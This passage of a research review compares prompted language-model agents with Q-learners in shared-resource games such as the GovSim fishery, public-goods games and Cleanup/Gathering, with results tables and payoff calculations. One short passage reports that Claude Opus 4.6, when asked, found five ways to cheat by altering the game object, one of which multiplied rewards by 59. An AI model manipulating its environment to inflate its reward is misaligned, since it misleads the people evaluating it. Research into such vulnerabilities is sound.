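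More seeds can't correct for an unrepresentative prompt. Let W be the number of wordings and S the number of seeds for each. If cooperation varies with a standard deviation of σ_w between wordings and σ_s between seeds, the standard error of the average is

√(σ_w²/W + σ_s²/(W × S))

Suppose that σ_w is 20 points and σ_s is 25. Two wordings with 100 seeds each give a standard error of 14 points. Twenty wordings with ten seeds each also take 200 games, but they reduce the standard error to 5 points, for a margin of error of about 10. Twenty wordings per model, with ten seeds each, is therefore a reasonable minimum for detecting large differences. For a model as sensitive to wording as GPT-5.2, σ_w could be 40, and the same precision would take about 65 wordings.

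Pairs of Q-learners often end up either cooperating or defecting almost all the time, so their results vary a lot too. Training 100 independent pairs keeps the standard error at or below 5 percentage points for one combination of settings, and the 1,000 pairs that Kasberger and colleagues trained bring it below 2. Researchers also need to repeat the training for several exploration schedules and starting values, just as they repeat the language-model games for several wordings.

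Researchers should also report the result for each wording, because an average of 60 per cent cooperation could come from one prompt with 98 per cent and another with 23. Fontana and colleagues asked their models questions about the rules and the history of play. Asking such questions for every wording would help researchers tell whether a model that defects has interpreted the payoffs correctly.

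## The GovSim fishery played by language models and by Q-learners

Language models and Q-learners have both played the fishery from GovSim, a set of simulated shared resources, under nearly the same rules. Such overlap is rare because, as *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) observes, reinforcement-learning work on shared resources usually studies learned policies rather than language-model agents. The results come from two papers, but the lake has the same size and growth rate in both.

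### A month on the lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, had five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then make their catches simultaneously. If they request more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish one ton at a time, giving each ton to a random agent whose request isn't yet filled. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses permanently. Otherwise the run ends after 12 months.

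After fishing, the program announces everyone's catch and the agents talk. The prompt contains these rules, a worked example of how the stock grows, and an instruction to each agent to maximise its own income "in the long run over many months". It does not include the game's length, so the agents cannot reason back from a known last month.

If all five take 10 tons every month, the lake refills each time and they end with 120 tons each.

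Now suppose one agent takes 50 while the others take 10. Only 10 tons remain, which double to 20. What the greedy agent gains from this depends on what the group does next:

- If all five rush for the last 20 tons, the greedy agent ends with about 54 tons and the others with 14.
- If they hold the stock at 20 by taking 2 tons each per month, it ends with 72 and the others with 32.
- If they stop fishing for two months, take 6 each in the fourth and then return to 10, it ends with 136 and the others with 96.

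So taking 50 tons beats steady restraint only if the rest of the group patiently restores the lake.

### Language models in 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Claude 3 and GPT families five times each. No model kept the resource from collapsing in more than 54 per cent of runs, averaged across the fishery and two games with the same mathematics, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories on a river. In the fishery alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo succeeded in all five runs, Claude 3 Opus in three, Qwen-110B in two and GPT-4 in one. The other models never did, and most of them emptied the lake in the first month. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, a replication, also found that larger models did better.

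Agents can keep the lake's fish population alive and still catch less than they sustainably could. GPT-4o was overcautious and caught only 71 tons per agent, while GPT-4-turbo caught 109, close to the sustainable 120.

The researchers also removed the discussion phase for the four most successful models. Averaged over the three games, the share of catches above the sustainable limit nearly doubled, from about 24 to 45 per cent. In the fishery, GPT-4o's share rose from almost zero to 32 per cent, yet its lake still lasted 12 months in every run, presumably because some agents took less while others took more. None of the four models lost its lake sooner without discussion. In the river game, however, GPT-4o survived only 2.4 months without discussion, compared with 9.2 with it. Piatti and colleagues call communication critical for cooperation, but their results support this better for the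 river than for the lake.

Adding one sentence to each agent's memory had a much larger effect: "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month". The researchers added it to prompt universalization, which means choosing the action one would want every player to choose. The program filled in F, which is 10 tons per agent when the lake is full. The table shows results for the fishery.

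| Model | Runs survived | Tons per agent | Runs survived with hint | Tons per agent with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 71 | 100% | 117 |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 49 | 100% | 88 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 20 | 100% | 109 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 20 | 100% | 79 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 21 | 60% | 42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 20 | 0% | 43 |

The hint combines a moral question, what would happen if everyone did this, with the answer to an arithmetic problem, the catch limit. GPT-4o's results suggest that the arithmetic matters a good deal. GPT-4o was overcautious without the hint, so a purely moral appeal to restraint should have made it fish even less, but it fished much more when the hint gave the limit.

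Further tests support the view that most of these models failed because they did not foresee the consequences of their catches. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch without a group, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time. Models that did better on this test also kept their resources alive longer (R² = 0.92). This correlation is weaker evidence than the hint, because stronger models tend to do better on most tasks.

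With the hint, Llama-3-70B survived every run in the fishery and the river game but still destroyed the pasture in the first month. The pasture version of the hint gives a limit in flocks of sheep and then mentions 10 hectares of grass, which may explain the failure.

### Language models in 2026

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes the closest recent equivalent to the original fishery. It tests eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, with five runs each. The lake and the growth rule are the same, but each agent needs 7 tons a month to survive. An agent that falls short draws on its savings and leaves the game permanently when they run out.

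In the basic version, 72.5 per cent of runs lasted all 12 months, and 52.5 per cent lasted without any agent starving. Some of the other surviving runs may have lasted partly because starvation left fewer agents to fish. Nobody has to starve, since the five agents together need only 35 tons a month and the lake can sustainably provide 50. These models therefore still fail often in a game that several 2024 models could not play at all. However, most of the eight are small or mid-sized, and the figures are averages, so results may differ widely between models.

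Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, reports better results. GPT-5, GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B kept a shared pool alive in every run, and only o4-mini sometimes failed, succeeding in two runs out of five. But the game is easier. Four agents share a pool of 120 units, and each can take at most 30. Taking 3 units earns an agent 1 point, but every unit left in the pool gives each agent 0.25 points, so the agent's net gain from taking those 3 units is only 0.25 points in that round. A GovSim fisherman keeps the full value of every ton. The success of GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, also suggests that the easier game explains much of the improvement.

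Changes to power and rules can affect how these groups fare. When Borah added a king who moves last and can take everything left, GPT-5 went from surviving every run to surviving none, while GPT-4o still survived them all. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), groups that elected a leader's policy had the best welfare and survival. Rehm let agents write and vote on their own laws, and the share of runs without starvation rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

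The wording of the prompt also matters here. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) kept GovSim's rules and only told the agents how they related to one another, for example that they trusted or distrusted each other. In groups of three, positive relations gave clearly better results than negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Compared with a prompt that didn't mention relations, positive relations improved results for some models and worsened them for others.

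Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, removed the discussion and the universalization hint. One prompt had each agent predict the others' catches and respond to that prediction. The other had each agent work out a division of the resource that all the agents would arrive at, then take its own share. The group's total catch was 207 tons with the first prompt and 400 with the second. So thinking about a shared plan can replace some of the discussion, at least when all the agents are copies that reason alike.

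### Q-learners on the same lake

Bharadwaj and colleagues rebuilt the fishery for Q-learners, keeping the original number of agents, capacity, growth rule and 12-month test. Each learner sees only the stock at the start of the month and chooses from eight catches: 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tons. It trains for a million steps with a discount factor of 0.9, then plays without random moves. The table gives averages over five training runs with five agents. "Random moves" is the share of moves each agent picked at random during training.

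| Learner | Random moves | Request at full lake (tons) | Months survived | Tons per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 48.4 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Independent | 10% | 42.8 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Team reward | 50% | 0.2 | 12.0 | 2 |
| Team reward | 30% | 5.2 | 12.0 | 62 |
| Team reward | 10% | 9.4 | 12.0 | 113 |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 50% | 26.2 | 5.4 | 50 |
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 100% | 10.0 | 12.0 | 120 |

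The independent learners empty the lake in the first month, as Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku did, and earn the same 20 tons each. Yet even a selfish learner can earn more by showing restraint. If the other four always ask for 10 tons, a learner that also takes 10 every month earns a discounted total of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 tons. If it takes 50 in the first month instead, 20 tons are left for the next month, when everyone's requests empty the lake and it gets about 4 tons, for a discounted total of about 50 + 0.9 × 4 = 53.6.

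But if the other four each ask for 50 tons, the fishery collapses whatever the fifth agent does. The fifth agent then gets 10 tons by asking for 10 and about 20 by asking for 50. Both restraint and overfishing are therefore equilibria, much as both cooperation and defection can be in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Early in training, conditions favour racing for the fish over holding back. The eight possible catches average 21.25 tons, so four partners moving at random request 85 tons between them on average. If a learner holds back, the others will probably take the fish it leaves the next month. Even if the partners had already learned to take 10 tons each, moving at random half the time would raise their combined average request to 62.5 tons, more than the lake can replace.

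The independent learners still failed when random moves were reduced to a tenth. At that rate, each partner would still ask for more than 10 tons in about 6 per cent of months, so the chance that at least one of four does so is about 23 per cent a month. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not report runs in which exploration gradually stopped or the tables started with optimistic values. Their tables started with values between 0 and 1, far below the value of 100 for sustainable fishing. Both settings can help Q-learners cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, so the result may not hold for all independent learners.

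### Why team-reward learners fish too little

When every agent's reward is the group's average catch, no agent gains by racing the others for fish. The agents' catches then depend almost entirely on how much they explored, and simple arithmetic explains most of the pattern.

If each of five agents moves at random with probability ε, random requests alone add up to about 106 × ε tons a month. The lake can replace 50. The agents can divide what is left among their deliberate moves, which gives each a deliberate catch of about

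(50 − 106 × ε) / (5 × (1 − ε))

The best deliberate catch is 8.8 tons when ε is 0.1 and 5.2 tons when ε is 0.3, and the learners requested 9.4 and 5.2 tons. When ε is 0.5, random fishing alone takes more than the lake can replace, so the best deliberate catch is zero, and the learners requested 0.2 tons. They had learned to make up for each other's random fishing. The random fishing stopped during the test, but they kept holding back and caught 2 tons each in a year.

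The best team-reward group caught 113 tons per agent but divided the catch unequally, scoring 0.70 on a scale where 1 means equal catches. The team reward depends only on the total, so it gives the agents no reason to prefer an equal split. The method also failed in large groups. With 200 agents and 10 per cent random moves, the fish stock collapsed in the first month, probably because one agent's catch hardly changes an average over 200.

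### How Kant-Q works

An independent learner estimates what it will earn by taking 10 tons given whatever the others do, while a Kant-Q learner estimates what it will earn if everyone takes 10 tons. After each month, the Kant-Q learner observes its own catch, the new stock and a bit that is 1 if all agents made the same request. If the bit is 1, the agent applies the ordinary Q-learning update to the entry for that request; otherwise it changes nothing.

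Each update therefore uses a month in which all agents acted alike. The partners' learning affects how often such months occur but not the values learned from them, so it doesn't shift the update target as it would for an independent learner. For a full lake and γ = 0.9, the table should approach the values below, assuming that everyone follows the best common plan afterwards.

| Everyone asks for | Each receives | Stock next month | Discounted total |
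|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 95 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 15 | 50 | 96 |
| 20 or more | 20 on average | 0 | 20 |

The highest value is for 10 tons. The universalization hint gives a language model the same answer, but Kant-Q has to learn it from experience.

To do so, the agents need enough months in which they all make the same request. With shared exploration, they agree on a random seed before training, so their random choices are identical and every step produces an update. All five then learn to take 10 tons, and so do groups of 200. With independent exploration, the chance that all five pick a particular request in the same month, when none of them currently favours it, is (0.5/8)⁵, or about one in a million. A million steps spread over 11 stock levels are far too few, so most entries keep their random starting values.

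The comparison with independent learners is therefore not quite fair, because Kant-Q succeeds when its agents have coordinated their random moves in advance, which the other learners could not do. When its agents explore without this coordination, the fishery lasts 5.4 months instead of one, but the fish stock still collapses.

### Exploiting a Kant-Q learner

Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that Kant-Q neither detects nor punishes an agent that behaves differently. Suppose four trained Kant-Q agents share the lake with a defector, which takes 50 tons in the first month while they take 10 each. The requests don't match, so the four learn nothing from the loss. When the lake holds 20 tons, and then 40, the four stop fishing because the best common plan is to let it recover. When it reaches 80 tons, they take 5 each and the defector takes another 50.

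A patient defector can repeat this every three months and take the last 40 tons in month 12. The defector ends the year with 240 tons, twice the sustainable catch, while each Kant-Q agent has 25. The learned policy is best only if everyone follows it, and it contains no response to an agent that defects.

A defector present throughout training would cause a different problem. If it always asked for 50, the other agents could match it only by asking for 50 too, so they would update only the entries for 50. At a full lake, that entry would approach 20 while the others stayed at their starting values below 1. The agents would learn to race as well, because they would have no evidence about other requests.

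Language models can at least react to a selfish newcomer. Piatti and colleagues added one to a group of four cooperating agents after three months and told it to make money without caring whether any fish remained. The fish stock survived in all five runs, though catches became less equal. In one run, the newcomer cut its catch after the others argued with it. But adding such a newcomer destroyed the resource in every run of the pasture and river games, so talking is not a reliable defence.

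### What the two versions do not share

The lake itself is matched closely, but the agents' situations differ in several ways.

- Talk. Language models can agree on a limit and complain when someone breaks it. The Q-learners cannot send messages, although Kant-Q's shared seed is a form of advance agreement.
- Actions. A language model can ask for any whole number of tons from 0 to 100. The Q-learners have eight options, one of which is exactly the sustainable catch.
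- Rules. The prompt explains how the stock grows, and the learners must discover this by fishing.
- Memory. Language models receive each agent's past catches by name. The learners see only the current stock, so they can tell that someone overfished but not who did it.
- Experience. The learners train for a million steps, with restarts from random stock levels. A language model has no practice on this lake before its first catch, and if that catch is too large it may not get a second.
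- Objective. Both pursue their own income, which is a better match than in many of the prisoner's dilemma studies. But the learners discount each month by a tenth, while the prompt only mentions the long run.

Sustainable fishing is easier for the language models because they are given the rules and can negotiate, but the Q-learners have far more chances to correct a mistake.

### Two ways to empty a lake

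Claude 3 Haiku and an independent Q-learner can both collapse the fishery in the first month, with each agent catching 20 tons, but probably for different reasons. Claude 3 Haiku fished sustainably in every run once it was given the limit. It was already disposed to limit its catch but apparently hadn't calculated how much it could take. The Q-learner has emptied the lake many times in training, and its Q-table assigns an empty lake a value of zero. It still requests nearly 50 tons because the other agents do the same, and requesting less would only leave more for them.

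The optimisation explanation fits the learners fairly well, since training on their own reward led them into the race, although exploration and starting values may have contributed. It doesn't fit the weak language models, which depleted the fishery without ever training on this game. Their failure looks more like poor planning, which belongs with the interface explanation. The success of GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo could reflect inherited norms, but it could also reflect their prompt, which asked for long-run income. Taking 10 tons is the best way to earn that if the partners also hold back.

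The reason recent models fail is less clear. The arithmetic should be easy for them, so collapses in 2026 may more often come from deliberate overfishing or a failure to agree. In Borah's game, the weakest of the six models was o4-mini, a reasoning model, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every run. This is weak evidence at most, because each model had only five runs.

Changing the partners would help separate the two causes. An agent could fish beside four programs that always request 10 tons. A Q-learner trained with them should learn restraint, because holding back is worth 100 and grabbing is worth about 54. A language model that can't foresee the consequences would still take too much. If it held back with these partners but overfished with copies of itself, it could foresee the consequences and was reacting to the other players.

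## Public goods: contributions and free-riding

In the fishery, a selfish agent with patient partners does best by limiting its catch. But in a single round of the linear public-goods game, a selfish player has no reason to contribute, because with N players and a multiplier m, it loses 1 − m/N of every token it gives. Repeating the game can make giving worthwhile, but a player who stops giving to punish a free-rider also hurts everyone who contributed.

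### One round, with and without reasoning

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) puts six models in groups of four. Each player has 100 points and either keeps or contributes all of them. The program doubles the pot and splits it equally among the four players, so a player who contributes loses 50 points overall and each of the others gains 50. The prompt calls the moves Option A and Option B, sets no goal and describes future interaction as uncertain. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 trials.

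| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96% | o1: 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 23% | DeepSeek-R1: 0% |

The two models in each row may differ in more than their reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely contributed even without reasoning. A better test keeps the model's weights fixed, as Li and Shirado also did by having GPT-4o write out a set number of reasoning steps before deciding. Its contribution rate dropped sharply at five or six steps and was 33 per cent at fifteen. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered the rate by 57.7 per cent.

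Both changes have side effects. The step-by-step answers had to follow a fixed data format, while the ordinary answers were plain text. Asking a model to answer again also encourages it to change its answer, and a rate that starts at 96 per cent has little room to rise. But random answers would give a rate near 50 per cent, so the 33 per cent at fifteen steps probably reflects a real effect of reasoning. In one trial, the last step the model listed was ensuring self-interest, a goal the prompt had not mentioned.

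GPT-4o moved towards the selfish choice without any training on the game, which supports the part of the optimisation explanation that concerns reasoning. The contrast between ordinary and reasoning models may not hold for newer releases. Most of the recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected in single-round games with or without reasoning, although the prompt asked the models for a high individual score.

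### Contributions over ten rounds

Li and Shirado then had groups of GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds, with 100 runs for each mix of the two models. The models did not know in advance that the game would repeat. Throughout the ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents contributed almost all the time, while groups of four o1 agents contributed about 20 per cent of the time.

The GPT-4o groups reportedly earned 3,932 points and the o1 groups 740. These numbers are consistent with a group's total gain over ten rounds compared with nobody contributing, which can be at most 4,000. If that is what they measure, the GPT-4o groups contributed about 98 per cent of the time and the o1 groups about 18 per cent.

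In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o's contribution rate started at 95 per cent and o1's at 20 per cent. The rates then moved closer together, and both ended below 50 per cent. Within mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than their partners. If only the two GPT-4o agents contribute in a round, they finish with 100 points each, the same as if nobody had contributed, while the two o1 agents finish with 200 each. Everyone also gets 200 when all four contribute. Groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

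Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tested larger groups. Ten agents played ten rounds with a multiplier of 3, so each contributed token returned 0.3 tokens to its giver. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 and wrote out their reasoning before each decision. The researchers replaced zero, one or two agents with bots that always gave everything. They also varied whether agents saw individual contributions or only the average, and whether they knew when the game would end. They ran each combination of model and conditions three times, for 108 games in all.

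Without bots, agents typically started by contributing about 55 per cent of their wealth and gave less over time. In the baseline condition, the share fell by about 3 percentage points per round. Adding one bot nearly stopped the decline, and adding two made contributions rise. Making individual contributions public helped about as much as adding one bot.

The decline looks like the familiar human pattern of fading generosity, but this was not the standard game. Agents carried their wealth from round to round, which can make early giving profitable. Suppose the other nine always contribute 55 per cent of what they have:

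1. An agent gives one extra token in the first round. It gets 0.3 back and is 0.7 behind, and each of the others is 0.3 ahead.
2. The others put 55 per cent of that extra wealth into the pot in the second round. The first agent's share is about 0.45, so it is now 0.25 behind.
3. The others are richer again and contribute more in the third round. The first agent gets another 0.86 and ends up 0.6 ahead.

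The agent's contributions can start high and then fall even if nobody rewards it for that pattern. A player who cares only about its own final wealth could therefore contribute a lot at first and stop near the end, so neither the high start nor the decline is strong evidence of how generous a player is.

An eleventh round is more informative because each agent played it once, with nine strangers, and had no later rounds to profit from. Each could give up to 10 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lot, but GPT-4.1 gave very little, even though it had contributed the most at the start of the main game. Earlier experience with the bots had no significant effect overall. The exception was GPT-4.1, which gave more if it had played with two bots in a game where contributions were public.

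Huynh and colleagues varied the multiplier in a three-player game announced to last ten rounds. Each player either contributed 10 units or kept them. A contributor loses a net 6.3 units at a multiplier of 1.1 but only 0.3 at 2.9. The models responded to this difference by contributing more at higher multipliers, whereas a purely selfish player in a single round would contribute nothing at either multiplier. Contributions started at about 40 to 60 per cent and fell over time. These averages partly reflect the prompts, which gave agents cooperative or selfish personalities. The selfish agents contributed in at most 2 per cent of cases.

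### Groups that can punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* used a public-goods game in which agents choose what kind of group to join. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each round has three stages:

1. Each agent joins either a group with sanctions or one without.
2. Each agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. The program multiplies each group's pot by 1.6 and divides it among that group's members.
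3. In the group with sanctions, members can spend up to 20 further tokens on each other. A token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and a token spent on punishment takes three from the target.

Agents cannot talk, and their labels change every round, so they cannot build reputations. The prompt names the public-goods game but gives the agents no goal. An agent earns 52 tokens a round if all agents contribute everything and none use sanctions, and 40 if none contribute. The table gives averages over five runs, except for the two models marked with an asterisk, which had one run each.

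| Model | Tokens contributed, of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less | Chose sanctions | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort* | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
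| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview* | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 39.8 |

The top four non-reasoning models reached high contributions and sustained them. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini's contributions eventually collapsed to zero, o3-mini's stayed near 10 tokens at low and medium effort, and those of the other two repeatedly rose and fell.

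The paper's conclusion that reasoning models become free-riders fits o1-mini and half of o1-preview's choices, but not o3-mini at low or medium effort, which gave about half its tokens in nearly every round. Its average contribution rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, though the last figure comes from a single run with frequent free-riding. GPT-4o's response to extra reasoning in the single-round game may therefore not carry over to every model, or to games with sanctions.

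Sanctions also change what a selfish agent should do. In a group of seven, a member who keeps all 20 tokens gains 20 × (1 − 1.6/7) = 15.4 tokens compared with contributing them. If each of the other six members spends one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18. Contributing to a group that punishes free-riders can therefore be self-interested, so the high contributions of the ordinary models are weaker evidence of generosity than they would be without sanctions.

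The models mostly preferred rewards to punishments, whereas people in the experiment this one copies punished more than they rewarded. Rewards only move tokens between members, but each token spent on punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. These losses probably explain why o3-mini did poorly at high effort. Its contributions alone would have given each agent about 47.5 tokens a round, but it earned 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished.

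Some of the generosity may come from misjudging the payoffs. Llama's output in one round stated that contributing everything would maximise the project's earnings and therefore its own. Before sanctions this is false, because a token returns at most 0.8 tokens to its giver in a group of two or more, and only 0.23 in a group of seven. Llama gave about 94 per cent of its tokens whether the multiplier was 1.2, 1.6 or 2.5. It had little room to give more, but a player that took its own return into account might have given less at 1.2.

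When the prompt described a community project instead of a public-goods game, o1-mini's share of very low contributions fell from 69.3 to 45.7 per cent, while Llama hardly changed. *Corrupted by Reasoning* treats this as a sign that the results are robust. That is right for the gap between the two models, but o1-mini's exact rate changed with the wording. Each altered game had only one run.

### Learners in the token game

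An independent learner should quickly find that contributing lowers its own payoff in a single round. In Li and Shirado's four-player game, contributing always earns 50 points less than keeping. If the other three players choose at random, their choices make a player's payoff vary with a standard deviation of about 43 points. After twenty trials of each action, the learner's estimate of the 50-point gap has a standard error of about 14 points, so a few dozen rounds are enough to detect the gap.

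The expected result is close to the behaviour of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 and far from that of GPT-4o, but it comes from a calculation rather than an experiment. We found no study that runs prompted models and agents trained from scratch in the same linear public-goods game, and the published experiments with trained agents are poor substitutes.

*Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (2024) has the closest settings, with four players, a multiplier of 1.6 and 25 rounds. Three of the players are reinforcement learners designed to resemble people who give when others give, and the fourth is a learner that tries to nudge them. The three players' cooperation partly reflects that design, so it isn't evidence of what reward alone would produce.

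*SA-IGA* (2018) trained three policy-gradient learners that start with some concern for the group's reward and adjust that concern as they learn. All three learned to contribute when its initial weight was 0.85. Such learners switched to free-riding when they met others who did not cooperate. The method is a public-goods counterpart to rewarding prisoner's dilemma players for each other's gains, and the results don't show what ordinary selfish learners would do.

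In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave Q-learners information about their surroundings and found that cooperation emerged more readily than among players who imitate others. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) covers similar work with players placed on grids or networks. That setting differs from a single fixed group, so a cooperation rate from one is not a benchmark for the other.

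The table compares the games that have a known multiplier m and group size N. The last column gives the lowest discount factor γ at which players can sustain full contributions by threatening to stop contributing permanently once anyone free-rides. A free-rider gains 1 − m/N per token now and loses m − 1 per token in each later round, so the condition is γ/(1 − γ) ≥ (1 − m/N)/(m − 1).

| Study | Agents | Players | Multiplier | Return to giver per token | Minimum γ |
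|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado | Prompted | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| *Corrupted by Reasoning*, all in one group, no sanctions | Prompted | 7 | 1.6 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Huynh and colleagues | Prompted | 3 | 1.1 / 2 / 2.9 | 0.37 / 0.67 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 0.25 / 0.02 |
| *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* | Trained | 4 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The trained agents share a group size with one prompted study and a multiplier with another, but no prompted study matches them on both. A direct test would take little compute. Researchers could train independent Q-learners in the four-player game with a multiplier of 2 and compare them with existing results for six language models.

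### Ten agents with one program

In Cleanup, contributing means leaving the orchard to clean the river. Gallego compares language models with a Q-learner in this game and in Gathering, where cooperating means leaving rivals alone. The language models only write a Python program, and ten copies of that program play.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The model reads the rules, a list of everything the program can see, a set of helper functions and a working example that walks to the nearest apple. The prompt asks for the highest reward per agent and explains that all agents will run the same code.
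2. A checker blocks unsafe code and runs the program for 50 steps. If it fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.
3. Ten copies play 1,000-step episodes on five random seeds.
4. The model receives its old program and the results, then writes a better version. It does this three times.

Gallego tested two kinds of feedback, one with only the average reward and one that also included measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. Efficiency is the total reward of all agents per step, so an efficiency of 1 means 100 points per agent over the episode. The table shows average efficiency, with three independent runs for each language-model setting.

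| Method | Cleanup | Gathering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, first program | 0.45 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, revised with reward only | 1.79 | 4.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, revised with all measures | 2.75 | 4.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, first program | −1.01 | 1.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, revised with reward only | 1.14 | 3.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, revised with all measures | 1.37 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with automatic prompt revision | 0.77 | 3.45 |
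| Nearest-apple program | 0.10 | 1.29 |
| Tabular Q-learner | −0.16 | 0.77 |

The best programs earned 275 points per agent in Cleanup, while the Q-learner lost 16. In Gathering, they earned 459 and the Q-learner earned 77. Apples grow in about 120 places on the Gathering map and take 25 steps to regrow, so no group can sustain more than about 4.8 apples per step. Gemini's programs were within about 5 per cent of that limit.

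The extra measures helped most in Cleanup. Too little cleaning reduces the orchard's growth and too much wastes effort, so opposite mistakes can produce the same low reward. Low sustainability suggests too little cleaning, while low equality suggests too much. With all the measures, the models wrote programs that sent more agents to clean as pollution rose. One program written with reward alone let only four of the ten agents clean. Gallego's explanation makes sense, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because Gemini's results ranged from 1.44 to 3.49 with all measures and from 1.16 to 2.57 with reward only.

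In Gathering, the best programs assigned each agent the apples it could reach first, and no agent fired its beam. Some programs written with reward as the only feedback had agents fire, but Gemini's average was almost the same under both kinds of feedback.

### Joint planning and the cost to individuals

The gap between 2.75 and −0.16 can't measure how willing each kind of agent is to contribute, partly because the language models could have beaten the Q-learner by copying the nearest-apple program, which Gallego gave them as their working example. That program never cleans or shoots, but it beats the Q-learner in both games.

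The programs also had the advantage of the full map and ready-made helper functions. They received the actual game object and could have altered it. When Gallego separately asked Claude Opus 4.6 to cheat, it found five ways, one of which multiplied an agent's reward by 59. The main experiments showed no sign of such cheating.

The Q-learner received seven features in Gathering and eight in Cleanup, such as the direction of the nearest apple. Its ten agents shared one table, and none of the features identified the agent. Two agents that observed the same features therefore had the same learned values, so the table couldn't assign the first agent to the river and the second to the orchard. The language models' programs received each agent's number and could make such assignments.

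The Q-learner's negative total means that its agents lost more points by firing beams or being hit by them than they gained from apples. This wasn't ordinary free-riding either, because agents that only pick apples can't score below zero unless someone fires at them. The training reward may have encouraged wasteful cleaning. Each agent's reward was half its own and half the group average, so a cleaning shot that loses 1 point in the game lowered the training reward by only 0.55, and cleaning also earned a bonus. The Q-learner did badly even with this partly cooperative reward, probably because its table is too coarse to link cleaning to apples that appear later and elsewhere. A deep reinforcement-learning agent might do better.

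The main problem is that one program controls every agent, and this would remain true even with a much stronger learner. Suppose firing a cleaning shot loses the agent 1 point and produces three extra apples, worth 1 point each, which the ten agents share equally on average. The cleaner gets 0.3 points back and loses 0.7 overall, so a selfish agent would not fire. But the group gains 2 points, which raises the average reward by 0.2, so a model instructed to maximise reward per agent will write a program that fires. That instruction amounts to a team reward, and the model never faces a conflict between its own reward and the group's because it has no agent of its own.

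Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, acknowledges this and describes the cooperation as a result of joint optimisation, not an equilibrium among self-interested agents. In this follow-up, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrites the prompts, helper functions and feedback that the program-writing model receives. With Gemini, the original set-up had an average efficiency of 1.93 in Cleanup, compared with 2.75 in the earlier paper, so the earlier figure may have been somewhat lucky.

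In the follow-up, when Opus optimised for efficiency, Gemini's programs reached 3.20, or 320 points per agent on average, but the worst-off agent ended with −211. An agent free to choose would have refused that role, since it would lose no points by standing still. When Opus instead optimised for the worst-off agent, that agent earned 290 points and efficiency fell only to 3.16. The main change was that agents took turns cleaning, which the efficiency objective did not reward.

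Taking turns doesn't make cleaning voluntary. To test whether a model would choose to have its agent clean, a researcher could fix the programs of nine agents and have the model write the tenth, with only that agent's score as feedback. If the model learned that its agent could skip its turn and keep the apples, its next version of the program would show whether the agent still cleaned. A trained reinforcement-learning agent could take the tenth place instead, with the same view of the map, helper functions and nine partners.

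## Gridworlds: willingness to cooperate and skill at moving

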